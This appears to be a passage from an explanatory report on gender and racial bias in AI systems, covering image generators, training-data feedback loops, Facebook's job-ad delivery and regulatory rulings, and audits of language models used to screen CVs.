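Suppose a training set has 100 pictures of mechanics, 20 of them women. If we leave out the pictures whose captions mention gender, about 56 men and 6 women remain, so women's share drops from 20% to about 10%. A generator that has learned the captions well should draw about 10% women for "a mechanic" and many more for "a female mechanic". It seems to have amplified the skew if we compare its 10% with the overall 20%, even though it has matched the share of women in the most relevant pictures, those whose captions don't mention gender.

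The captions also used some words in other senses. Many of the "presidents" in the training pictures ran companies or associations, but Stable Diffusion usually drew a national leader. The "teachers" included people who taught yoga or classical guitar, while the generated ones were in classrooms. Seshadri and colleagues therefore used embeddings to select the captions most similar to each prompt. They also tried using the training captions themselves as prompts.

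| Comparison for Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Average amplification |
| --- | --- |
| Neutral prompts, all captions naming the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Neutral prompts, captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Neutral prompts, most similar captions | 6.76 points |
| Neutral prompts, most similar captions without gender words | 4.35 points |
| Captions used as prompts | 0.68 points |
| Captions without gender words used as prompts | 2.05 points |

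Combining the two ways of choosing captions removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The 0.68 figure is less informative than it looks because many of those prompts said whether to draw a man or a woman, and the generator followed that instruction 98% of the time. The 2.05 figure is a better measure, and it is still small.

Some amplification remained after matching. The average was too small to distinguish from zero for two of the four prompts, but it was still 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of" an occupation. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that other differences between prompts and captions may be responsible. They also couldn't separate the generator's contribution from that of CLIP, which turned the prompts into numbers, because OpenAI hasn't published CLIP's training data.

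Guidance may account for part of the remaining amplification. Detailed captions often imply who is in the picture through clothing or setting, so guidance has less to exaggerate than it does with a short prompt that leaves this open. This would explain why amplification is small with full captions and larger with some neutral prompts, but the study didn't test guidance.

Another limit is that Seshadri and colleagues left out occupations that were mostly one gender in the training pictures and mostly the other in the generated ones. The older Stable Diffusion versions drew teachers and social workers mostly as men, so these averages could miss that kind of male default. The result is therefore stronger evidence about models exaggerating existing majorities than about defaults.

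The result also doesn't help somebody who types "a mechanic" and gets almost only men, but it does change the explanation for those pictures and perhaps the remedy. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that developers could rewrite training captions to be more like the prompts people use.

A direct repeat of this comparison on a newer generator is hard to find, partly because many developers don't publish their training data. Roos and colleagues accepted the comparison's explanation and chose not to calculate a training baseline for Stable Diffusion, because doing so properly would have meant repeating the whole matching procedure.

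In their 2025 study of LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues found that a straight line relating women's share of the training pictures to the model's bias explained most of the differences between words. Allowing the line to curve explained only one to three percentage points more. We would expect a clear S-shaped curve if a generator strongly exaggerated every majority, so this fits the view that such exaggeration is modest. But the researchers didn't match captions to prompts, and they tested only early versions of Stable Diffusion.

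### When outputs become training data

People post AI-generated text and pictures online, where developers may collect them to train the next model. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) examined the text, but not the pictures, on more than 5 million webpages. Hardly any had AI-generated text before 2022, but by August 2026 the estimated share was almost a quarter. The increase was fastest on pages that few others link to, so a developer who favours widely linked sites would collect less AI-generated text.

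The simplified guidance formula shows how such a loop could work. Suppose a generator with *w* = 2 learns from pictures with 70% men, and each later generator learns only from the previous one's output. Men's share of the output would be 84%, then 97%, then 99.9%. If half of every training set still consisted of human-made pictures with 70% men, men's share of the output would level off at about 96%. At *w* = 1, it would stay at 70%.

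*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) similarly finds that adding a model's outputs to its training data does little harm when the two have about the same skew. A model that always guesses the majority is therefore a much riskier source of training data than one that keeps the original proportions. A larger share of human-labelled data also reduces the harm.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) tested the loop on a small language model, using about 28,000 short biographies of people in 28 occupations. In one version, the model received the opening of each real biography and wrote the rest, so about half of the text was its own. In another, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples. The researchers trained the model on the results and repeated this for five rounds, either continuing with the same model or restarting from an earlier version each time.

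After each round, the model read real biographies and chose between the right occupation and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. The gap score below measures how much its success differed between men and women in the same occupation, with zero meaning no difference.

| Round | Same model, real openings | Same model, three examples | Restarted, real openings | Restarted, three examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
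| Before the loop | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

The gap was larger at every measurement during the loop than before the loop began, and the changes often followed existing stereotypes. For example, the model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors. Much of the increase came in the first round, and in one version the gap later shrank almost to its original size. By then, that model scored 24.6% on a general knowledge test with four options per question, about what random guessing would achieve, so the smaller gap was hardly an improvement.

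Proskurina and colleagues warn that bias can grow before the usual measures show a problem. In the version with real openings and the same model, the gap widened in the first round while the knowledge score barely changed. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better), fell from 16.1 to 10.6 over the five rounds. But the researchers calculated it on each round's training text, much of which the model had written, so some of the improvement probably shows only that the model was good at predicting its own writing. The model was tiny by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently.

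Results for pictures have been more mixed. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced between 20% and 100% of the real pictures in two training sets with ones from Stable Diffusion. They then trained a version of CLIP and two captioning models on the new sets.

As the share of generated pictures rose, the CLIP model's gap between age groups widened in a test of finding the right picture for a caption. On one of the test's two picture sets, the gap between men and women narrowed and the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed about the same. Half of the CLIP results showed no clear trend. One of the captioning models became more biased by skin tone, but the other didn't.

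Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why the generated pictures didn't do more damage. The real pictures were already very unbalanced, and a labelled part of one dataset had about ten times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned people. Stable Diffusion also blurred many faces, which may have made it harder for the new models to learn anything about gender or age. Better generators draw clear faces, so this protection may not last.

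Their design probably also limited amplification because they generated each replacement picture from the original caption, and Seshadri and colleagues found almost no amplification under that condition. People who post AI pictures online may have typed only a short prompt such as "a CEO", and training on those pictures could add more skew.

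## Who is shown job advertisements, and whose work gets recommended?

In tests on Facebook, job advertisements for lumberjacks went mostly to men and those for supermarket cashiers mostly to women, although the advertiser had asked to reach both. The skew comes partly from the platform's predictions about who will click, and probably also from other advertisers, who often pay more to reach women. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France have ruled that Facebook's system discriminates by gender.

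### How an advertisement finds its viewers

An advertiser chooses an audience, such as all adults in the United States, and a budget. The budget is often enough to reach only a small part of that audience. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) typically got about 1,500 views for $20 from a list of 30,000 people. The platform decides who sees the advertisement, a step called delivery.

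Each time a user loads a page with room for an advertisement, the platform runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. Meta, which owns Facebook, picks the advertisement with the highest total value:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The quality score rates the ad's picture and text. Advertisers usually let Meta choose the bids within their budget.

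Suppose an employer bids $2 per click, and ignore the quality score. With invented numbers, three auctions might go like this:

| Viewer | Predicted chance of a click | Value of the job advertisement | Value of the best rival | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A man | 1% | 2 cents | 1.5 cents | Job advertisement |
| A woman whom a shop also wants to reach | 1% | 2 cents | 3 cents | Shop |
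| A woman whom the system expects to click less | 0.5% | 1 cent | 1.5 cents | Rival |

The employer made the same bid for all three people, but only the man sees the job. Real auctions vary from user to user, so the audience is usually skewed towards men rather than entirely male. It may also be skewed because more men happen to be online that day. An outsider who only counts viewers can't tell these causes apart, so researchers have had to design tests that rule some of them out.

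### Executive jobs for simulated men

In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015) tested Google's advertisements with simulated users. In May 2014 their program opened 1,000 fresh browsers and randomly declared half of them male and half female in Google's settings. Every browser visited the same 100 job websites and then collected the advertisements that Google placed on the Times of India website.

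An advertisement for a coaching service for executive jobs paying "$200k+" appeared 1,852 times in browsers with their gender set to male and 318 times in those set to female. The researchers also trained a classifier to guess a browser's declared gender from its advertisements, and it was right 93% of the time. The browsers differed only in their gender setting, so it must have affected which advertisements they received.

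The result depended heavily on one advertiser. When the researchers repeated the test in July, the coaching service's advertisements appeared only 48 times, all for male browsers. The classifier's accuracy fell to 55%, which could easily be chance. Some of the differences in May also didn't follow a stereotype. An advertisement for training as a youth counsellor appeared 310 times for male browsers and never for female ones.

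Datta and colleagues couldn't tell whether the coaching service had asked Google to target men or Google's system had favoured them by itself.

### The price of reaching women

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, could rule out deliberate targeting because they ran the campaign themselves, with a small careers website. Their Facebook advertisement offered information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They set it to reach both men and women over 18 in each of 191 countries. It received 28% more views from men than from women overall, and 45% more among people aged 35 to 44.

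Women clicked more often than men when they saw the advertisement (0.167% of views, compared with 0.131%), so a system that learned only from clicks should have favoured them. Women were also more active on Facebook than men. The gap between how many men and women the advertisement reached was not clearly related to women's education or employment in each country.

Lambrecht and Tucker's preferred explanation is that advertisements cost more to show to women. Facebook's suggested bids averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men, or about 12 cents higher among people aged 25 to 34. The campaign had the same maximum bid for everyone, so it would have lost more of the auctions for women. Data from a separate retailer suggest that advertisers may pay more to reach women because women who clicked on its advertisements were more likely than men who did so to put something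 in their shopping basket. The researchers call this evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive", because they couldn't see the auctions.

The size of the skew depends on the baseline here too. Women received 44% of the views. According to the paper, they were 59% of Facebook's active users worldwide and 44% of its profiles, so their share of views was 15 percentage points below the first baseline and equal to the second. Neither baseline fits well, because the campaign gave small countries more weight than they would get by population.

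Similar advertisements in the United States also reached fewer women than men on other platforms. Women received 44% of the views on Twitter, 41% on Google's advertising network (excluding viewers of unknown gender) and 14% on Instagram. Instagram was the only platform where the researchers found that women clicked less than men, so predictions of who would click may have added to the skew there.

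Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested the price explanation more directly in *Discrimination through optimization* by running identical advertisements on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% men at very low budgets and less than 45% men at high ones, as we would expect if women cost more to reach. An employer with little to spend may therefore reach fewer women than men without knowing it.

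Facebook's rules against discrimination blocked one seemingly easy solution, a separate budget for women. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns for men and women, Facebook rejected the advertisement because a job advertisement wasn't allowed to exclude either gender.

### What Facebook's software saw in the picture

Price can't fully explain who sees an advertisement, since advertisements with the same budget and target audience can reach very different people. Ali and colleagues ran advertisements for bodybuilding and cosmetics at the same time. Men were over 75% of the viewers for bodybuilding, and women were over 90% for cosmetics. Most of the difference came from the pictures. When the advertisements had only a link and a blank image, men were 48% of the viewers for bodybuilding and 40% for cosmetics, and adding text or a headline changed little.

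The researchers then made some pictures 98% transparent. People saw a white square, but software could still read the image. When the target audience was all US users, pictures chosen to appeal to men reached an audience that was about 60% men, and pictures chosen to appeal to women reached one that was about 45% men. The invisible versions gave much the same results as the visible ones. Viewers couldn't have reacted to a picture they couldn't see, so this is strong evidence that Facebook's software recognised what was in it and predicted who would be interested.

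Ali and colleagues also advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures. Facebook doesn't report viewers' race, so the researchers built an audience from North Carolina's voter records. They chose white voters from some areas and Black voters from others, then inferred each viewer's race from their location.

In the most extreme cases, advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was up to 85% women, and for taxi jobs up to 75% Black. All the advertisements ran at the same time with the same budget and target audience, so competition from other advertisers can't explain these differences by itself.

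The people shown a job advertisement didn't always match the people who do the job. Women were over 65% of those who saw the janitor advertisements, although most US janitors are men. Perhaps the system treated the job as similar to housekeeping, which mostly women do, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

### Jobs that need the same qualifications

A skew in who sees a job advertisement may be lawful if it only reflects qualifications the job really requires, because US employment law allows employers to prefer people who have them. Facebook could argue, for example, that more men than women are qualified to cut down trees. To check for skew that qualifications couldn't explain, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, advertised pairs of real vacancies that required similar skills but were at companies with different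 shares of women.

| Job | Company with fewer women | Company with more women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% in car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery shops) |

If delivery depended only on qualifications, both advertisements in a pair should reach about the same mix of people. The researchers tested each pair on three audiences in February 2021. On Facebook, there was a significant difference in all nine tests. For example, Instacart's advertisement reached a higher share of women than Domino's, and Netflix's a higher share than Nvidia's.

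Eight of the nine tests on LinkedIn found no significant difference. The researchers used this formula:

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are women's shares of the two sets of views, p is their share of both sets combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of views. A Z above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as significant. In one LinkedIn test, women accounted for 232 of Instacart's 426 views (54.5%) and 233 of Domino's 474 (49.2%). Z is about 1.6, so the difference could be due to chance.

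For the same audience, the sales advertisements differed by six points in the opposite direction, with the jewellery shop's advertisement reaching fewer women. LinkedIn's results therefore look more like noise than a consistent skew, whereas on Facebook Z was at least 11 for the sales jobs. However, the LinkedIn tests were small enough that they could miss a skew of a few points. The researchers also needed viewers' locations to infer their gender, and LinkedIn hid the location of 31% to 43% of viewers in these tests.

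People with equal qualifications may have different interests. If women are more likely to click on Instacart's advertisement, a system designed to maximise clicks will show it to more women. To see how much this mattered, the researchers asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, instead of those most likely to respond. The gaps became smaller, but the difference was still significant in at least two of the three tests for each job. The employer's choice of objective can therefore add to the skew, but it doesn't explain all of it.

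Imana and colleagues conclude that Facebook may be responsible for unlawful discrimination. They don't claim that it has broken the law, partly because it is unclear whether this US employment law applies to advertising platforms.

### Meta's changes in the United States

In 2019 Facebook stopped letting employers target job advertisements by age or gender, according to *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (2023). The 2021 tests showed that this change couldn't remove skew that arises during delivery. The group Real Women in Trucking later brought a legal charge against Meta, citing more than 75 job advertisements that had gone mainly to men.

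In June 2022, Meta settled with the US Department of Justice over housing advertisements. It agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which adjusts an advertisement's delivery while it is running. Meta began using the system for housing advertisements in 2023 and later extended it to job and credit advertisements, according to *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024).

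The system's baseline is the audience that the advertiser chose. It gives more weight to people who have seen more advertisements of any kind in the past 30 days. For gender, the measure is:

variance = ½ × (|men's baseline share − men's actual share| + |women's baseline share − women's actual share|)

If the baseline is 50% men and the advertisement's views are 40% men, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10 percentage points. The system then changes the bids to bring the views closer to the baseline. Meta must keep the gender variance below 10 points for 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views. The baseline does not depend on who currently does a job, so if a hospital advertises for nurses to an evenly split audience, about half of the views should go to men.

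Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system by running the same advertisements with and without it. They turned it on by labelling non-housing advertisements as housing. Racial variance was above 10 points in all 18 tests without the system and below 10 points in all 18 with it. Gender variance was already below 5 points in 15 of 18 tests, so there was less to correct.

Meta's correction system changed the audience for a hair-product advertisement much less when the researchers gave it the job label instead of the housing label. Black users made up 60–65% of the audience without the system, 43–44% with the housing label and 55–60% with the job label. Meta has no legal target to meet for job advertisements. The comparison used one advertisement, which wasn't for a real job, and measured only race. It gives reason to doubt Meta's correction for jobs, but it doesn't show how much gender skew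 remains.

With the balancing system on, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each thousand people rose by 12%. The settlement also measures balance by views instead of people, so with an even baseline, showing a job once to each of 100 men and 100 times to the same woman would count as perfectly balanced.

### The Dutch and French rulings

In Europe, equality bodies have ruled on job advertisements. The campaign group Global Witness ran tests in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa. Advertisements for mechanic jobs went mostly to men and those for preschool teaching jobs mostly to women, the US news station KVIA reported. The tests led to complaints from the Dutch rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann and the French women's foundation Fondation des Femmes.

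The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Meta had discriminated by gender when showing job advertisements to Dutch users. According to HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*, the institute found that the system reinforced stereotypes by showing "typically female professions" to women. KVIA reports that Meta had not shown that its system didn't discriminate, and that the institute said Meta must revise it. Meta therefore had to answer the evidence against it, whereas outside researchers must infer the causes without seeing Meta's data.

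The French Défenseur des Droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It called the system indirect discrimination, which means that a seemingly neutral practice puts one gender at a disadvantage without a good reason, even if nobody intends it. Global Witness had brought the case with Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, a group for women engineers, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*.

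Kumararajah writes in *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability* that Meta had three months to outline corrective measures. Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) that the company rejected the ruling in November.

### Songs, books and social media posts

A system that recommends songs, books or posts also predicts what each user will respond to. Its recommendations affect the people who made the work as well as the people who see it. If a music service rarely recommends women musicians, they may lose listeners and income, even if every listener is happy with the songs.

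Fairness is often harder to define for recommendations than for the delivery of job advertisements. Ali and colleagues advertised lists of top albums to the same audience of Black and white users. White users made up 80% of those who saw the advertisement for country music, 13% for hip-hop and 45% for a general list. The researchers accept that the system may be working as intended if this reflects real differences in taste.

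Choosing a baseline is difficult for artists too. Suppose women made 30% of the songs in a catalogue and receive 20% of all plays, but half of the songs one listener plays are by women. A playlist with 30% of its songs by women would match the catalogue and exceed women's share of all plays, but fall below their share of that listener's plays. If the service learns from plays that its own recommendations produced, an early skew can persist or grow.

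In late 2025, some LinkedIn users said their posts reached more people after they changed their profile's gender to male. LinkedIn replied that it doesn't use gender to decide how widely to show a post. Its system could still favour one gender if it responds to topics or writing styles that differ between men and women on average. But if gender isn't an input, changing only that setting should have no effect.

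Comparing one person's posts before and after the change is a weak test. The topic and timing differ, and a few posts may do much better than the rest for unrelated reasons. Users whose reach rose also have more reason to talk about it than users whose reach stayed the same. If someone also rewrites their profile or changes their style, the test no longer isolates the effect of gender.

A stronger test would randomly assign a gender to many similar accounts and have them post comparable material at the same time, much as Datta and colleagues did with browsers. Imana and colleagues point out that most platforms forbid such experimental accounts. Their LinkedIn study doesn't answer the question either, because it tested advertisements, not ordinary posts.

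### Careers suggested by a chatbot

People can also ask a chatbot which job would suit them. For *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked ChatGPT with GPT-5 to advise 12 male and 12 female invented Italian graduates under 35, with a balanced mix of fields and experience. They submitted each profile three times, for a total of 72 answers.

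The suggested job titles (p = 0.27) and industries (p = 0.38) did not differ significantly by gender. GPT-5 suggested human resources jobs five times for women and once for men, and operations or technical jobs three times for women and six times for men. Differences this small could be due to chance, but 72 answers are too few to rule out a modest skew.

The model also gave three adjectives for each person, for a total of 108 for women and 108 for men. These differed more clearly:

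| Type of adjective | Example | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relational and emotional | Empathetic | 27 | 11 |
| Leadership and influence | Ambitious | 13 | 25 |
| Practical and reliable | Determined | 21 | 37 |

The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002). However, three adjectives came from each answer and nine from each profile, and the test treats them all as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

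A longer version of the study, *Gender bias and propagation of stereotypes in GenAI-assisted recruitment* (2026), also tested the reverse, giving 114 real LinkedIn job advertisements to GPT-5 and asking it to describe the ideal candidate, including whether the person was female or male. GPT-5 chose a man for 81 (71%). It chose a woman for every human resources job and a man for every job in operations, technical work and manufacturing.

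This result is consistent with the first experiment. GPT-5 can suggest similar jobs to men and women who state their gender, and still choose a man when it has to pick a gender for the job. Being limited to two options may also exaggerate a slight lean towards men.

Ullasci and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 amplifies the bias in its training data, but they compared its choices only with an equal split.

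## Do AI hiring tools favour men or women, white or Black applicants?

Different tools favour different groups, and the same tool can favour men for one job and women for another. When researchers ask chatbots to judge otherwise identical CVs, the chatbots often slightly favour women. The experiments conflict on race, but in a study of about four million real applications, a screening company's software recommended Black applicants less often than white ones.

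### Amazon's abandoned tool

Amazon abandoned an experimental program for screening CVs after internal audits found gender bias (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, *Who Gets the Callback?*, 2025). Reuters first reported this in 2018 and said the problem was clear by 2015. The program had learned from CVs sent to Amazon, mostly by men, and began to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's".

A program trained on past applications learns which words distinguish the CVs an employer liked from the rest. If few of the successful CVs mention a women's team or college, the phrase counts against later applicants who use it, even though nobody wrote a rule about women. Amazon edited its program to ignore the word "women's" but still couldn't rely on it. Other words on a CV can also indicate gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that even "softball" is linked to gender in word embeddings, and CVs are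 full of hobbies and clubs.

Amazon published no figures, so outsiders don't know how large the skew was. The case is also a poor guide to newer tools, because Amazon's program was trained on one employer's records, while most experiments since 2024 have tested general language models.

### Ranking CVs by similarity

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested embedding models. A recruiter could use such a model to rank CVs by how close their embeddings are to the job description's, much as a search engine built on CLIP ranks pictures for a query. The model outputs only embeddings, not assessments of the applicants.

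The researchers used models from Mistral AI, Salesforce and Contextual AI, according to the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024). They covered nine occupations and added 120 first names associated with white or Black men or women to the CVs.

Brookings' *Gender race and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports that CVs with white-associated names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests. In the 27 gender tests, men's names did better in 51.9% and women's names in 11.1%, with no clear difference in the rest.

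The 85.1% figure is the share of tests in which white-associated names had an advantage too large to put down to chance, not the probability that a white applicant beats an equally qualified Black one. In a big enough test, even a small advantage can meet that standard, so the figure shows how consistent the preference was but not how strong it was.

Some of the advantage may come from how common the names are. Wilson and Caliskan found that the results depended on how often a name appears in text and on the length of the CV. If a rare name makes a CV look less like a typical document for the job, people with rare names will rank lower whatever their race.

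### Scoring one applicant at a time

Chatbots gave different results. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them on about 361,000 invented CVs. Each CV had randomly assigned work experience, education and skills, and a name that suggested a race and a gender. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3 70B scored the CVs from 0 to 100.

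All five gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. The researchers give these figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025):

| Name suggests | Score compared with a white man's | Chance of scoring at least 80, compared with a white man's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Black woman | +0.38 points | +1.7 percentage points |
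| A white woman | +0.22 points | +1.4 percentage points |
| A Black man | −0.30 points | −1.4 percentage points |

About 35% of all applicants scored at least 80, so a Black man's chance of doing so would be roughly 34% and a Black woman's 37%. These differences are small, but comparing applicants only by race would have missed most of them. If each racial group is half women, Black applicants score on average only 0.07 points below white applicants, because Black women's higher scores nearly offset Black men's lower ones.

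Wilson and Caliskan also found Black men at a disadvantage. The two studies therefore agree about Black men and disagree mainly about women.

In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that language models slightly favoured both women and candidates who weren't white. They suggest that the further training developers use to correct biases may overshoot. Later training similarly made OLMo 3 more likely to choose women for its stories. Differences in this training may also explain why the embedding models behaved differently, since they don't write replies to users and their developers have less reason to train them on how to talk about women or Black people.

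### Choosing between two applicants

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 language models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and asked each model to pick the better candidate. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again, so that any difference between the CVs would cancel out.

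The 22 models chose the woman in 56.9% of 30,690 usable answers across 70 professions, and each model favoured women by a statistically significant margin. Adding a line to the CV stating the candidate's gender raised the figure to 58.9%. The preference disappeared when Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and used each label equally often for men and women.

The same models showed almost no preference when they rated each CV alone on a scale from 1 to 10. Women's ratings averaged 0.09 standard deviations higher than men's, and no single model's gap was statistically significant. A forced choice can turn a tiny preference into a large one. If a model would rate a woman's CV 8.02 and a man's otherwise identical CV 8.00, it could pick the woman every time it had to choose between them.

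Rozado's CVs were deliberately similar in quality, so the models had little besides the name to decide on. In a pool of hundreds of applicants with very different qualifications, the name would probably determine fewer choices. The 56.9% figure is therefore a better guide to a choice between two finalists than to the first round of screening.

The models chose the first candidate listed 63.5% of the time, an effect about twice as large as that of gender. An employer who pastes in CVs alphabetically could therefore give Adams a larger advantage over Young than women had over men in this experiment. Adding pronouns such as "she/her" or "he/him" after a name also slightly raised a candidate's chance of being chosen, for both men and women.

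Other researchers have also found models that favour women. *JobFair*, an earlier study described in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), tested ten models on real, anonymised CVs from health care, finance and construction. Seven of the ten were biased against men in at least one industry.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, compared with men, women were more likely to be hired and rated as qualified by a chatbot, but it recommended lower pay for them.

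### A general tilt and a stereotype

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi tested six mid-sized open models on 332,044 real job advertisements from an Indian government website. Each model read an advertisement and recommended one of two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", for an interview. The researchers didn't use CVs or first names, partly because a name can also suggest social class.

Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral AI, chose the woman 1.4% of the time, and Google's Gemma chose her 87.3% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 was the most balanced, at 41.0%. A researcher who tested only one of these models could have reported a strong preference for men or for women, depending on the model.

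The models had no information about the candidates except their gender, so they were in effect choosing which gender suited the job, as GPT-5 did when Ullasci and colleagues asked it to describe ideal candidates for Italian vacancies. The results show the models' stereotypes clearly, but they probably overstate how much gender would matter if the models also had CVs.

Despite their opposite overall preferences, the models had similar stereotypes, and were more likely to recommend men for construction and women for personal care. Even when the researchers adjusted each model's cut-off so that it chose women half the time, the models sorted men and women into different occupations. Most also recommended women for lower-paid jobs. The pay gap ranged from about 9% for Llama 3.1 to 57% for Ministral, while the older Llama 3 recommended women for better-paid jobs on average.

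A model can favour one gender overall and also show a stereotype that varies by occupation, much as image generators can have both a default and a stereotype. Rozado's results show both patterns. The models preferred women on average in all 70 professions, though the difference for carpenters could be chance, and the preference tended to be stronger in professions with more women (a correlation of 0.48).

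### The 2026 PNAS study

*Automating inequality?*, a study by researchers at Bocconi University in Milan published in PNAS in November 2026, provides the clearest evidence that language models can stereotype men and women without favouring either in hiring. The plan, which Elass (2024) registered in advance in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, was for language models to write CVs for women, men and people of unstated gender, and then screen those CVs.

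In the main experiment described in Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six models wrote 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations. The average gap between men's and women's screening scores was close to zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and at an advantage in some female-dominated ones.

Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, gives the sizes of the effects in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026):

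| Measure | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| Screening score in the most segregated occupations | About 2.7% |
| Recommended pay, on average | 1.6% lower for women, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000 |
| Chance of passing the first screening where under 10% of workers are women | 4.8 percentage points lower for women |

The score gap is small, but it can matter when many applicants score close to the cut-off. The pay gap is much smaller than the real one in the labour market, but unlike the score differences, it didn't average out to zero.

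Carrasco Farré says the result explains why earlier studies contradicted each other, since losses for women in some jobs and for men in others cancel out when averaged. That can only be part of the explanation. An and colleagues found that women scored higher in both male-dominated and female-dominated occupations, and the models Rozado tested favoured women in almost every occupation. A different mix of jobs can't reconcile those findings with a loss for women in male-dominated work, so the overall gender bias must also differ between models or between ways of prompting them.

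The results can depend on how a model learns the applicant's gender. In the PNAS study, stating the gender didn't always produce the same pattern as implying it with a name. The results also differed between models.

The CVs also differed by gender. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still tell with 81% accuracy whether a model had written a CV for a man or a woman. Removing names may therefore not be enough to hide gender in applications written with a chatbot. In what appears to be an earlier version of the study, Elass and colleagues reported that the bias against women grew when models both wrote and screened the applications. Giving the models more detail about education and experience reduced some differences in the writing, but asking them to be neutral left much of the bias in place.

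This research was all in English and based on the US labour market, but a Mexican study found a similar pattern. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) created more than 14,000 CVs for six kinds of work and changed only the name and stated gender. CVs for truck drivers scored higher when the applicant was presented as a man, and those for nurses and primary school teachers scored higher when the applicant was presented as a woman. Chief financial officer was an exception, with the model favouring women.

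| Study | Models | Task | How the model could tell gender or race | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | Rank CVs by similarity to a job description | First names | White-associated names ahead in most tests, and men's names ahead more often than women's |
| An and colleagues | 5 chatbots | Score one CV from 0 to 100 | Names | Women slightly ahead, Black men usually behind |
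| Rozado | 22 language models | Choose between two CVs | First names, sometimes a gender field | Women chosen 56.9% of the time |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | 6 open models | Choose a candidate from a job advertisement alone | "Mr." or "Ms." | Women chosen 1.4% to 87.3% of the time |
| *Automating inequality?* | 6 language models | Write CVs, score them and suggest pay | Stated gender or names | Average score gap near zero, with opposite gaps in different jobs |

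The models, tasks and signals all change from row to row, so these studies can't show which of the three matters most. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) reports that many studies test a single set of conditions and rarely confirm that their method could detect a bias. The models that An and Rozado tested are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may favour different groups.

### The four-fifths rule

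US regulators have a rule of thumb for deciding when a gap deserves attention. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who pass a stage of hiring, and the impact ratio compares two such rates:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

Under the four-fifths rule, the selection has an "adverse impact" on the group if the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant. This suggests possible discrimination but does not prove it, because an employer may be able to show that the selection method serves a real need of the job.

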